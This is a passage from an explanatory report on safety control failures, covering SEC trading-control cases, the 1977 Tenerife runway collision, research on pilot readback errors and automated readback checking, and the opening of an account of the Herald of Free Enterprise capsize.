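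Rules on the software itself covered exchanges but few brokers. In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which requires exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading venues to have policies for the capacity and resilience of their systems, test changes and correct faults promptly. One commissioner, Kara Stein, objected that it covered about 44 organisations and left out more than 4,400 broker-dealers, according to a meeting summary by the industry association SIFMA, *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI*. Treasury & Risk (2014), which used Knight as its example of a broker's malfunction, reported that the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said the agency would consider brokers separately.

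That took until 2023, when the SEC proposed to include broker-dealers above a certain size in assets or trading activity (WilmerHale, 2023). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others from the same period (Hemmerich and Pinedo, 2025, *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules*). A router like Knight's therefore still falls mainly under the market access rule. Later cases under that rule show how a firm can have an automatic block and still lose its protection.

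On 20 August 2013, just over a year after Knight's loss, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned the firm's conditional orders for options into live ones, all priced at $1, and sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour. Electronic circuit breakers should have shut off the flow once messages exceeded a certain rate, but an employee lifted several of them, and the SEC (2015) found that the staff responsible did not fully understand the firm's policy on lifting them. Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million, which cancelled trades and price adjustments reduced to about $38 million, according to the legal blog SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. The firm paid a $7 million penalty. The SEC also found, as a separate failure, that Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders once it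 passed its limit.

Merrill Lynch set some order limits too high to stop erroneous orders. For one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, more than 60 times the daily volume. Erroneous orders passed through such limits at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and some share prices collapsed and recovered within seconds. The firm paid $12.5 million, then the highest penalty under the rule, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016).

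A smaller case resembles Knight's more closely, because a wrong label let orders bypass a check. A broker's control paused any customer order larger than 40 per cent of a stock's average daily volume, but exempted orders that the broker routed internally. A coding error classed one trading strategy as internal although its orders went to public markets. In January 2023 an order to sell 140,000 shares, nearly four times the stock's average daily volume, went through unchecked, and the price fell from 13 cents to 0.02 cents in under a minute. Nasdaq cancelled 76 trades, and the broker paid a $70,000 fine, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock*.

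Regulators have since focused on whether the blocks work. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, recommends in *Market Access Rule* that firms test whether "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, trigger when an order crosses a limit. It still finds firms that set unreasonable limits or exempt certain types of order. For "soft" blocks, which a person can override, it advises firms to record the reason for each release and have a supervisor review it. TD Securities had no adequate system for reviewing such overrides until July 2025, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*.

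Staff at the New York Stock Exchange also left a system in the wrong state in January 2023, when they started a backup system for maintenance and forgot to turn it off. Overnight it sent signals that 2,824 stocks had already opened, so the main system skipped their opening auctions the next morning. The SEC imposed a $9 million penalty under Regulation SCI (InvestmentNews, *SEC hits NYSE with $9M penalty over 2023 opening auction failure*, 2026). The exchange has since added monitoring to confirm that the auctions have taken place.

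## Tenerife, 1977: a radio clearance taken for permission to take off

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off run at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife without permission and hit a Pan Am 747 that was still taxiing along the same runway. The collision killed all 248 people aboard the KLM aircraft and 335 of the 396 aboard the Pan Am aircraft. The total of 583 deaths is the highest of any aviation accident.

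At Knight Capital, the eighth server received a clear message but ran the wrong code. At Tenerife, the actuator was a crew of three, and the messages were spoken over a shared radio channel. The tower controller, who was also the controller in STAMP's sense, never gave the takeoff command that the crew carried out.

Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation (1978) concluded that the fundamental cause of the accident was that the KLM captain took off without clearance (*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash*). Most of the words and times below come from transcripts that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, published in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a study of the accident for training.

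### Two aircraft and one radio channel

The KLM and Pan Am aircraft were on Tenerife because a bomb had exploded in the terminal at Las Palmas, on the neighbouring island of Gran Canaria, and the authorities had diverted much of the incoming traffic to Los Rodeos. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway beside the only runway, so departing aircraft had to taxi up the runway, turn round at the far end and take off in the opposite direction. KLM went first, and the tower sent Pan Am after it with instructions to leave the runway by the third exit on the left.

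Low cloud was drifting across the airfield. Between 17 and 5 minutes before the accident, the reported runway visibility fell from 2–3 kilometres to 300 metres. The controller could see neither aircraft, and the airport had no ground radar. He knew their positions only from what the crews told him by radio, so one frequency carried both his commands and the feedback he received.

The crews had trouble with the taxi instructions from the start. The controller first told KLM to leave the runway at what sounded like the third exit, and KLM's first officer (the co-pilot) replied that they would take the first. The controller then told them to go straight to the end of the runway and turn round instead. Half a minute later KLM asked again whether to turn off at the first exit, and the controller answered "Negative, negative".

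In the Pan Am cockpit, the captain thought he had heard "first" where the controller had said "third". His first officer asked again, and the controller replied, "one, two, three, third, third one". This cleared up the number but not which exit counted as the third, and the exits had no signs. Shortly before the KLM aircraft began its takeoff run, one of the Pan Am pilots was still wondering aloud how the controller was counting. The Pan Am aircraft had passed the third exit and was near the fourth when the KLM aircraft hit it.

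### The last minute

A departing crew needs a *route clearance*, which tells them where to fly once they are in the air, and a separate *take-off clearance*, which allows them to start rolling. The KLM crew had neither when they reached the end of the runway and turned round. They received the route clearance while lined up for departure, where a crew normally expects the take-off clearance.

At 17:05:41 the first officer said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC [air traffic control] clearance", apparently because the captain had begun to advance the throttles. The captain answered, "No, I know that. Go ahead, ask." The first officer then told the tower that KLM was "ready for takeoff" and was "waiting for our ATC clearance". This asked for both permissions at once, and the controller answered the second request. He gave the route: a radio beacon to head for, an altitude, and a heading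 to follow after a "right turn after takeoff". He got the flight number wrong, but the crew understood that he meant them.

The table shows what happened next.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:06:09.6 | KLM's first officer starts repeating the route to the tower |
| 17:06:11.1 | KLM's brakes come off |
| 17:06:12.3 | The KLM captain says "Let's go ... check thrust" |
| 17:06:14.0 | KLM's engines start to accelerate |
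| about 17:06:17 | The first officer ends his message with "we're now at takeoff" |
| 17:06:18.2 | The tower answers "Okay" |
| 17:06:20.1 | The tower adds "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you" |
| 17:06:20.3 | Pan Am's first officer, at the same moment, radios that they are "still taxiing down the runway" |
| 17:06:25.5 | The tower asks Pan Am to "report runway clear" |
| 17:06:29.6 | Pan Am replies "Okay, we'll report when we're clear" |
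| 17:06:32.4 | KLM's flight engineer asks his captain, "Is he not clear, then?" |
| 17:06:35.7 | The flight engineer has repeated the question, and the captain answers "Oh, yes" |
| 17:06:40.5 | The Pan Am captain sees the KLM aircraft's lights |
| about 17:06:49 | The aircraft collide |

The captain released the brakes a second and a half after the first officer began to repeat the route. He had already started when the tower and Pan Am next transmitted, so the only recent message that could have prompted him was the route clearance.

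Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation found the tower's "Okay" incorrect but irrelevant, since the take-off had begun about six and a half seconds earlier. That reasoning holds for the decision to start the take-off but is less convincing for the decision to continue it. The aircraft had barely begun to move when the controller said "Okay", and another 25 seconds passed before the first officer called out V1, the speed above which a crew normally carries on with a take-off. An objection from the tower during that time could still have stopped the crew, but "Okay" did not sound like one.

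### What the radio garbled

Only one episode in the exchange was a fault of the channel. Aircraft and towers take turns on a single frequency, and two stations that transmit at once interfere with each other. Their transmitters are never tuned to exactly the same frequency, so a receiver that picks up both produces a tone equal to the difference between them. Two signals 1,000 hertz apart, for example, produce a 1,000-hertz whistle over both voices.

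The controller told KLM to stand by just as Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and the overlapping transmissions caused a whistle in the KLM cockpit. It lasted about three seconds according to the Spanish investigators, and almost four according to the FAA. It covered the two messages most likely to have stopped the take-off. The controller's "Okay" came just before the whistle and was clear, so the crew heard what sounded like approval, then a whistle over the words that withdrew it.

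Neither the controller nor the Pan Am first officer could tell that this had happened, because a radio of this kind does not receive while it transmits. Each had good reason to think that his own message had arrived. A reply from KLM would have shown whether the messages had arrived, but none came, and about five seconds later the controller turned to Pan Am without asking for one.

Accounts differ on how clearly the crew could hear the order. The Spanish investigators thought that reception was not as clear as it should have been but that the message was still intelligible. The FAA describes it as hard to hear. This affects how much the captain is to blame, because one of the four failures that the Spanish investigators listed against him was not obeying the instruction to stand by. If the whistle kept him from understanding the order, he did not disobey it, and the failure lay in the radio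 channel and in the lack of any procedure for noticing the silence afterwards.

### What people heard and misunderstood

The first officer's "we're now at takeoff" reached the tower in full. The controller, who had not given permission and did not expect the aircraft to move, took it to mean that KLM was in position and ready. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood that the aircraft was taking off either. Some listeners have heard the last words as "uh, taking off", and the recording does not settle the point. The Pan Am crew did not take the phrase as a definite announcement, but it made them uneasy enough to report their own position, and their report overlapped with the tower's order on the radio.

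The route clearance also arrived intact, and the first officer repeated it correctly. According to the FAA, the crew mistook it for permission to take off. This explanation is reasonable, since the captain had just asked his first officer to get a clearance, and the one that arrived contained the word "takeoff". His emphatic "Oh, yes" half a minute later is also consistent with a belief that he had permission to take off.

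However, the misunderstanding cannot be the whole explanation, because the captain had begun to advance the throttles before any clearance came. When his first officer objected, he agreed at once that they had no clearance. His hurry probably affected how he heard the ambiguous message that followed. The Spanish investigators wrote that he decided to take off as soon as he heard the clearance, but did not say whether he thought it permitted takeoff. He died in the collision, so nobody can be sure.

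### What the captain decided

The flight engineer had heard the tower ask Pan Am to report the runway clear and Pan Am promise to do so. He correctly suspected that Pan Am was still on the runway and raised this twice. The captain dismissed the concern about eight seconds before the first officer called V1. It is uncertain whether braking then would have prevented the collision, but the information needed for the decision had reached the cockpit.

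The controller may have made the message a little easier to miss by calling the aircraft "Papa Alpha". In the other exchanges that the FAA prints, he calls it "Clipper", Pan Am's usual radio name. A pilot half listening for "Clipper" might not have connected the message with the aircraft on his runway, though the flight engineer did.

Half a minute earlier, the first officer had stopped the captain by speaking up. This time, he was in the middle of an eight-second radio message when the captain released the brakes, and the crew had no other effective check on the captain. According to the Spanish investigators, the first officer should then have asked for take-off clearance or pointed out that they did not have it. Instead, he added the ambiguous phrase to the end of his message, possibly as a warning to the tower.

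The captain's rank probably mattered too. He was KLM's chief flight instructor, and the first officer had flown only 95 hours on the 747. The investigators thought the captain's "great prestige" made it hard for the other two to imagine him making such an error, and that this might be why neither objected again. In STAMP's terms, the crew was a small control structure in which the other two could send the captain feedback but had no accepted way to overrule him.

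A command from much higher up contributed to the captain's hurry. In December 1976 the Dutch government had tightened the limits on how long crews could work. Captains could no longer choose to extend a crew's day, and one who exceeded the limit risked a fine, prison or the loss of his licence. The limit was so complicated to calculate that KLM urged crews to telephone the company for it. The captain radioed Amsterdam from Tenerife, and the operations office told him that there seemed to be no problem if he left before a certain time. The law was meant to keep crews rested, but with the weather closing in it put pressure on the captain to leave.

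This was a different kind of flaw from the ones on the runway, because the Dutch rule did take effect. The company applied it and the captain tried to comply. The rule itself is a candidate for an unsafe control action, because it may have been unsafe in a context that its drafters had not considered. The FAA similarly recommends that such rules leave some room for special circumstances.

### Where the collision fits in the Handbook's list

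Leveson and Thomas's 2018 list includes the case in which a controller sends no command but the actuator responds as if it had received one. This case best describes the Tenerife accident. The tower correctly withheld take-off clearance because another aircraft was on the runway, but the KLM crew took off anyway. The same category includes a hydraulic valve that applies an aircraft's brakes without a signal, whereas the KLM crew acted on a message they had received.

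The tower made other decisions in the same few minutes, and an analyst who examines one of those would classify the accident under a different item in the list.

| The tower's decision | What happened | Form of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold take-off clearance from KLM | KLM took off | The actuator responds although the controller has sent no command |
| Give KLM its route | The first officer repeated it correctly and the captain started the take-off | The actuator receives the command correctly and responds inadequately |
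| Tell KLM to stand by | The whistle covered the order and the aircraft kept rolling | The actuator receives the command in the wrong form, or not at all |
| Tell Pan Am to leave by the third exit | Pan Am passed that exit and was still on the runway | The actuator receives the command correctly and responds inadequately, if the command was feasible |

The condition in the last row matters. The third exit required a 148-degree turn off the runway and another at the other end, while the fourth required two 35-degree turns. A study by the American pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), concluded that the second turn at the third exit was a practical impossibility for a 747. The controller had chosen this exit because it was the first one that led to a clear stretch of taxiway. If ALPA was right, he had a mistaken model of what the aircraft could do, and the order was wrong when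 he gave it. The problem then stayed hidden because the crew, amid confusion over how to count the exits, never told him that they could not make the turn.

The Spanish investigators also counted the tower's practice of sending aircraft along an active runway as a contributing factor because it could be dangerous, although the rules allowed it. Congestion left the tower little alternative. But with two aircraft on the runway in fog, they would stay apart only if each crew heard, understood and followed its instructions.

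### The dispute over the cause

The Spanish inquiry took 18 months, according to Time's *A chilling plane crash report*, and focused on the captain's failures. He took off without clearance, did not obey the order to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and told the flight engineer that the other aircraft had left. The investigators treated the communication as secondary. They wrote that the overlapping transmissions "possibly contributed", and separately listed the ambiguous phrase as inadequate language that did contribute. They also asked how such an experienced pilot could have made so basic an error, and answered with a list of pressures on him that a STAMP analyst would also have started from.

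Dutch investigators put more weight on the crew and the tower misunderstanding each other. KLM nevertheless accepted responsibility for its crew's actions and compensated the victims' families. Australian Aviation, which printed an American translation of the official report as *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979), wrote that the investigation was still causing controversy around the world.

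ALPA's study dealt largely with runway conditions, including the turn at the third exit and what each crew could see. Visibility around the Pan Am aircraft fell from about 500 metres to less than 100 shortly after it entered the runway. The KLM aircraft turned round in fairly clear air, with the next cloud about 900 metres ahead and drifting towards it at about 12 knots. The KLM pilots could therefore see an apparently empty runway while the Pan Am aircraft was inside the cloud. This evidence weakens one of the Spanish criticisms, that the Pan Am crew contributed to the accident by missing its exit and not asking which one the tower meant. The Spanish investigators considered that point minor, since the Pan Am crew never said it had left the runway and twice said it had not.

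The Spanish and Dutch accounts conflict less than the quarrel suggests, because they are strongest on different parts of the sequence. The timing supports the Spanish account of the moment when the brakes came off. The captain had been ready to go without any clearance, and the only message he had received since then was a route. The Dutch emphasis is more useful for the 38 seconds that followed, when the tower misunderstood the announcement that should have alarmed it and interference distorted the order that should have stopped the aircraft. Only the second and third of the four listed failures depend on how much the captain could make out through the whistle.

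### Reserving the word "take-off"

Between 17:05:44 and 17:06:20, KLM and the tower used the word "takeoff" four times on the radio, but never to give permission for it. The first officer said that they were ready for takeoff, the controller mentioned a turn after takeoff, the first officer said that they were "at takeoff", and the controller told them to stand by for takeoff.

The Spanish investigators recommended that crews comply exactly with instructions and clearances, and that everyone use standard, concise and unequivocal language. Their third and most specific recommendation was that controllers avoid the word "take-off" in route clearances and leave enough time between a route clearance and a take-off clearance.

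Under current international radio procedure, controllers and pilots say "take-off" only when a controller gives or cancels permission to take off, and when the crew repeats that message. At all other times they say "departure". A controller who has to give a route to an aircraft already on the runway first tells the crew to hold position.

Under these rules, KLM would have reported that it was ready for departure, and the controller would have replied first with an order to hold position and then with a route that began with a turn after departure. A captain impatient to leave would have heard no mention of "take-off" that he could mistake for permission.

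The rule also helps the controller notice a mistake. In 1977 a third "takeoff" in half a minute gave him almost no information, because the word had already been used twice in harmless contexts. Once people say it only in connection with an actual permission to take off, a crew that uses it without having received one alerts the controller that something is wrong, and he does not have to work out whether "at takeoff" describes a position or an action.

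Reserving the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling a take-off clearance also helps when a transmission is damaged. If interference wipes out the first half of "stand by for take-off", the rest sounds like permission, whereas no part of "hold position" does. Engineers try to design valves so that a loss of power leaves them in the safe position, and the reserved word does something similar for speech. The weak point is the cancellation, because it has to contain the word "take-off".

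The rule does not clear a blocked radio channel, and it might not have stopped a captain who had started to advance the throttles before he had any clearance. It also depends on both people using the agreed words under pressure, in what may be a second language for both. A crew that repeats a clearance correctly may still do something it has not repeated. The first officer read back the route accurately, but the crew began its takeoff without clearance.

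Airlines addressed the problem inside the cockpit separately, through crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges and junior crew members to persist with them. This training might have changed the outcome at Tenerife even with the old wording, because the flight engineer had already worked out that the other aircraft was still there. The FAA's lesson from the accident is that he should have insisted.

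Neither measure covers a controller who gives the wrong clearance. The FAA pairs Tenerife with a collision at Los Angeles on 1 February 1991, in which a USAir Boeing 737 landed on top of a small SkyWest airliner that was waiting on the runway. The controller had cleared both aircraft to use it. The USAir crew heard a proper landing clearance and carried it out correctly, but the command itself was unsafe. Aircraft also kept entering runways where they should not have been. In August 2007 the FAA launched a programme against such incursions, and it names the 1977 collision as one of the reasons.

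## Reading instructions back: how it works and how well

A *readback* is a receiver's repetition of a message, which lets the sender check that it arrived as intended. In the *hearback*, the sender listens to the repetition and corrects any mistake in it. Medical and industrial teams call the whole exchange *closed-loop communication*. It is the standard defence against the communication flaws in STAMP's list, although at Tenerife a correct readback did not prevent the take-off.

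### Send, repeat, correct

Closed-loop communication has three steps, according to *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* (2025), a trial in veterinary resuscitation training. The sender makes a request to a named receiver, the receiver acknowledges it aloud, and the sender confirms that the acknowledgement arrived.

Naming the receiver matters because when an instruction goes to a whole room or radio frequency, each listener may assume that somebody else will act. If nobody answers, the sender knows that the message may be lost. Repeating the instruction back exposes a misheard number or a forgotten item, and sometimes shows that the wrong person has replied. The sender can correct these errors only in the last step, and only if they are still paying attention after the instruction feels finished.

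An air traffic controller who hears a correct readback usually moves on to the next aircraft without confirming it, so the pilot cannot distinguish approval from inattention. The crew of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sailed in 1987, had a similar habit of reporting only when something was wrong. Medical teams are supposed to confirm a readback aloud, but often do not. *Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care* (2022) analysed players' chat messages in a training game and found that receivers usually confirmed a request, but the person who had made it usually did not respond to the confirmation.

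### What people have to repeat

Flight crews must read back the safety-related parts of any clearance or instruction that a controller gives by voice, according to SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* (2026). These always include route clearances, assigned altitudes, headings and speeds, and any instruction to enter, land on, take off from, cross or stop short of a runway. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, asks national authorities in its audits whether they ensure that crews and controllers comply.

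American practice is looser. The US pilots' manual only suggests reading back the numbers in altitude and heading assignments, according to *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009). Controllers have to check whatever readback they get, but by custom they do not insist on a complete one for radio frequencies. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) examined 150 exchanges between ground controllers and pilots at New York's Kennedy airport and found that "See ya" was an acceptable reply to an instruction to change frequency. Controllers were much stricter about orders to stop short of a runway.

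Nuclear plants use the same loop, which they call three-way communication, and other industries have copied it. HPOG's *3-Way Communication*, a fact sheet for oil and gas operators, tells the receiver to paraphrase the message but repeat equipment names, specific instructions and data word for word. Paraphrasing tests understanding better than repetition does, because a person can repeat a sentence without understanding it. However, it also makes the wording less exact, which is risky on a radio channel where the listeners may not share a first language. The fact sheet also makes the sender responsible for checking that the receiver has understood.

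*Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* says that the recipient of a message should confirm both that it was clear and that the task is complete. The second confirmation comes after the work, so it covers part of the control path that an ordinary readback cannot.

### Counts from recorded radio traffic

The basic method is to listen to tapes and compare what controllers said with what pilots repeated. For *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993), a former controller and three pilots reviewed 47 hours of tape from eight American en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Of the 3,576 clearances on the tapes, pilots read back 71 per cent in full and 12 per cent in part, and acknowledged 6 per cent with only "roger" or similar. Another 3 per cent got no answer, so the controller had to repeat them. Pilots read back 27 clearances (0.76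 per cent) incorrectly, and controllers missed three of those errors.

Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues also analysed ten hours of tape, from June 2016, in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control Center* (2017). They found nine wrong readbacks in 1,169 clearances and instructions (0.77 per cent), and controllers missed two of them. Eight of the nine concerned a radio frequency.

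The two studies agree closely, but that agreement depends on their shared definition of an error as a critical item that differs from what the controller said. Prinzo and colleagues coded 51 hours of busy en-route traffic from 2006 more strictly and found errors in 4.0 per cent of 3,799 readbacks. A further 67.4 per cent left something out but got nothing wrong. Nearly all of those omissions were words such as "point" in a frequency or "thousand" in an altitude, whose absence rarely confuses anyone. Pilots therefore get about 1, 4 or 71 per cent of readbacks wrong, depending on the definition, and the 71 per cent figure is a poor measure of safety.

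Controllers closer to airports appear to miss more readback errors. Chen and colleagues reviewed studies from the 1990s in which tower controllers left 40 per cent of wrong readbacks uncorrected, although pilots made such errors in no more than 1 per cent of cases. A later study of approach control, which guides aircraft in and out of airports, found errors in 6 per cent of readbacks and no correction for 92 per cent of those errors. Differences in method may explain much of the gap between these results. Prinzo and colleagues also suggest that controllers may correct the errors they notice only when those errors could affect safety or traffic. Recordings don't show whether a controller missed an error or chose not to correct it.

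Old figures are still in use in this field. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), on speech recognition for air traffic control, puts errors at between one in a hundred and one in sixteen communications and says that en-route controllers can catch up to 90 per cent of wrong readbacks. Cardosi's tapes, now more than thirty years old, give almost the same rate, with three of 27 wrong readbacks missed.

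### How many errors survive in 10,000 instructions

If pilots read back a share *e* of instructions wrongly and controllers miss a share *m* of those errors, then controllers miss *N* × *e* × *m* errors in *N* instructions. With the 2016 figures, pilots would read back 77 of 10,000 instructions wrongly, and controllers would catch 60 of those errors and miss 17.

| Source of the rates | Wrong readbacks in 10,000 | Share uncorrected | Errors that survive |
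|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, en route, 1993 | 76 | 11% | 8 |
| Lennertz and colleagues, en route, 2016 tapes | 77 | 22% | 17 |
| Tower studies of the 1990s, reviewed by Chen and colleagues | up to 100 | 40% | up to 40 |
| Later approach-control study, reviewed by Chen and colleagues | 600 | 92% | 552 |

The figure of 17 is uncertain because it rests on only two misses in nine. A standard 95 per cent interval for the share missed runs from about 3 to 60 per cent, which would leave anywhere from 2 to 46 errors. The difference between the first two rows is therefore not evidence that controllers got worse.

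The formula also leaves out instructions that pilots did not read back. In Cardosi's sample, pilots answered 6 per cent of clearances with only an acknowledgement. If they misheard those as often as the rest, about five more errors per 10,000 clearances would get through, and controllers could not have caught them by listening. Conversely, some wrong readbacks are slips of the tongue by pilots who heard the instruction correctly and will follow it.

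Most uncorrected readback errors cause no accident. Chen and colleagues estimated one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without authorisation) for every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors at American towers. They assumed one wrong readback per hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers, and their estimate requires that rate to hold day and night for six years. Quiet nights must produce fewer errors, so the risk from each one is probably higher than they calculated, though still small.

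### What the loop does for medical teams

Medical researchers have mostly measured whether teams close the loop, and have learned less about what happens when they do. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (2025) reports that teams in the trauma resuscitations it observed used closed-loop communication for 111 of 151 medication orders (73.5 per cent) and 13 of 21 blood orders (61.9 per cent), though the blood sample is very small. The study was prompted by an earlier case in which a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive after an incomplete verbal order. No further event of that severity occurred during the observations, so the study could not show whether closing the loop prevents harm.

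*Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* reports an association between reading instructions back and faster, more efficient work during resuscitation. *Flexible knowledge repertoires* (2012) cites studies of obstetric emergencies in which teams that closed the loop handled critical tasks more efficiently than teams that communicated less clearly. Reading back may not be the cause, because a well-drilled team may both repeat its orders and work fast. In that case, making a poor team repeat its orders would help less than the comparison suggests.

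### Why wrong readbacks get past a listener

In one exchange on Cardosi's tapes, a controller told a crew to descend to 17,000 feet, gave them the local air pressure for their altimeter, and asked them to keep to 200 knots. The pilot read back the altitude correctly but said 300 knots and got the pressure wrong. The controller corrected the pressure, which was the last thing he heard, but missed the wrong speed. In another case, a crew cleared to descend to 12,000 feet read back "two thousand", and the controller's next message gave only the altimeter setting.

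Cardosi attributes missed readback errors to expectation. The controller knows what the answer should be and tends to hear it, and by the time the pilot replies, the controller's attention may already have moved to the next clearance. Workload makes this worse, because on a crowded frequency controllers speak faster and pilots have less time to reply in full. Lennertz and colleagues found that voices occupied the channel 35 per cent of the time on average, but 64 per cent in the busiest hour. The busiest times came with heavy traffic and bad weather, when crews were most likely to need the radio.

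Distraction can have the same effect in light traffic. In August 2009 a light aircraft and a helicopter collided over the Hudson River, killing nine people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US investigators named a controller's unrelated telephone call as one of several probable causes, because it distracted him from his duties, including correcting the pilot's readback of a radio frequency.

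Pilots make more readback errors when clearances are longer. In Cardosi's sample, the error rate was 0.4 per cent for clearances with one piece of information and 1.4 per cent for those with four. Clearances with five or more made up about one in twenty of the total but accounted for roughly a quarter of the errors. Pilots also repeated less of these long clearances. Partial readbacks contained errors in 2 per cent of cases, against less than 1 per cent for full ones, and the controller could not check whatever the pilot left out. Cardosi advised controllers to put no more than four pieces of information in an unexpected message.

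In 29 exchanges on the same tapes, the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and 62 per cent of these mismatches went uncorrected. In one exchange, the pilot corrected the controller, who missed the correction, and the two kept using different flight numbers until the aircraft left the frequency. Each instruction still reached the right aircraft, which is presumably how people get into the habit of letting mismatches pass, and that habit weakens the check on who is speaking.

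The readback loop can also encourage the errors it is meant to catch. Cardosi describes pilots who are unsure of a clearance and read back their best guess, trusting the controller to object if it is wrong. The controller may take a confident readback as a sign that the pilot heard correctly. Asking for a repeat is safer, and pilots did so after 1.4 per cent of clearances.

The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the error rates. Cardosi found no relation between the 27 errors and similar call signs, foreign accents, fast speech or bad weather, but 27 cases are too few to rule out a relation. A tape also cannot show how busy a controller was.

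### Software that listens for errors

A program could compare each readback with the instruction before it and alert the controller to a mismatch. Chen and colleagues tested part of such a system on recordings from Kennedy airport. After training on 127 hours of air traffic speech, their recogniser got 15 per cent of controllers' words wrong and 32 per cent of pilots'. They simulated alerts for only one instruction, the order to stop short of a runway. Pilots read it back completely in 199 of 220 cases, and the software would have raised a false alert in 18 of those 199.

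A false-alert rate of 9 per cent is a problem because almost every readback is right. At the 2016 error rates, the software would produce about 900 false alerts in 10,000 instructions, while controllers without it would have missed only 17 real errors. For useful alerts to equal false ones, the false-alert rate would have to fall below 0.2 per cent. Current systems should do better than the older recogniser that Chen and colleagues used for convenience, but the target will remain hard to reach because the errors are so rare.

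Recent work uses large language models, which better handle the many ways pilots phrase a reply. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an unmodified language model with a small trained classifier that also flags unfamiliar kinds of exchange. The system classified 91.05 per cent of exchanges correctly and proposed the right correction for 96.63 per cent of the faulty readbacks. The test data were partly synthetic, so these results do not show how well it would work on a noisy live frequency. The paper's abstract links faulty readbacks to about 80 per cent of aviation incidents, but that figure comes from a survey of all kinds of miscommunication.

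It is also hard to decide which differences between an instruction and its readback deserve an alert. Controllers at Kennedy accepted readbacks that reordered the items or left out the direction of a turn. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) proposes judging language models by the consequences of their mistakes. In its examples, an "ehm" before a correct readback is harmless, but a reply without the assigned heading leaves the controller unable to verify that the aircraft will fly the right track.

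### Words received, action taken, effect achieved

A correct readback shows that the receiver heard the right words. In STAMP's terms it is feedback from the control path, and it arrives before the actuator has done anything. A pilot may repeat "one eight zero" and still turn the dial to 190, and a nurse may repeat a dose correctly and pick up the wrong syringe. The receiver may also misunderstand the instruction. Deng and colleagues attribute the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo to a misreading of a place in the departure order as permission to enter the runway. A crew can make that mistake even after repeating its place in the queue correctly.

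Data link, which sends controllers' instructions to the cockpit as text, removes some of these errors. The message goes to one aircraft only, so no other crew can answer it by mistake, and the pilots can reread it. Accents and people talking at the same time can't garble it, whereas nearly 2 per cent of the transmissions on the 2016 tapes were wholly or partly blocked. Lennertz and colleagues estimated that the first version planned for American en-route airspace could carry the kinds of message that made up 46 per cent of controllers' transmissions. These include frequency changes, which accounted for most of the wrong readbacks on their tapes.

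However, a controller can still send the wrong clearance or choose the wrong aircraft, and a pilot can misread the text. A pilot can acknowledge a text message without repeating its contents, so a misreading that a spoken readback would have exposed may go unnoticed. Some aircraft load the new frequency directly from the message, which prevents misdialling, but the pilot still has to select it, and Lennertz and colleagues note that a crew may fail to do so.

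The remaining option is to check the result. A controller watching a radar display will see an aircraft descend through the altitude it should have held, whichever step went wrong. But SKYbrary notes that a missed readback error may go undetected until then. By that point the aircraft may already be too close to another one. Readback is therefore worth keeping even with a good display, since it can stop an error before anyone acts on it.

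Direct observation also has to be of the right thing. The panel light at Three Mile Island showed only whether the valve had power, so it gave the operators little more information than a readback would have. When a process responds slowly, as with a drug or a large aircraft, the team needs both the receiver's report that the task is done and a later check of the patient or display. Without the report, they don't know when to start waiting and can't distinguish a slow effect from an order that nobody carried out.

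## Herald of Free Enterprise, 1987: safety orders that were not carried out

On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, Belgium, for Dover with its bow doors open, because the man who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin. Water ran onto the vehicle deck as the ship picked up speed. About four minutes after passing the outer harbour wall the ferry capsized, and only the shallow water kept it from sinking completely. The accident killed 193 people, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. Britain set up the branch as a result of the disaster.

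Mr Justice Sheen led the court of inquiry with four assessors. Its report, *mv Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987), is the main source on what happened on board. It confirmed 188 of the deaths, those of 150 passengers and 38 crew.

The ferry's operator, Townsend Thoresen, had given the right order. A written instruction of July 1984 made the officer who loaded the main vehicle deck responsible for ensuring that the doors were secure when the ship left port. This was a standing order for every sailing, so nobody spoke it on the evening of the accident and there was nothing to read back. The company could not tell whether anyone had carried it out on a particular departure.

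### Water on the vehicle deck

Vehicles drive onto a roll-on roll-off ferry at one end and off at the other. As Leveson explains, most ships have watertight compartments below the waterline that confine a flood to one part of the hull, but the Herald's vehicle deck was a single open space. Water that came in at the bow could spread along it.

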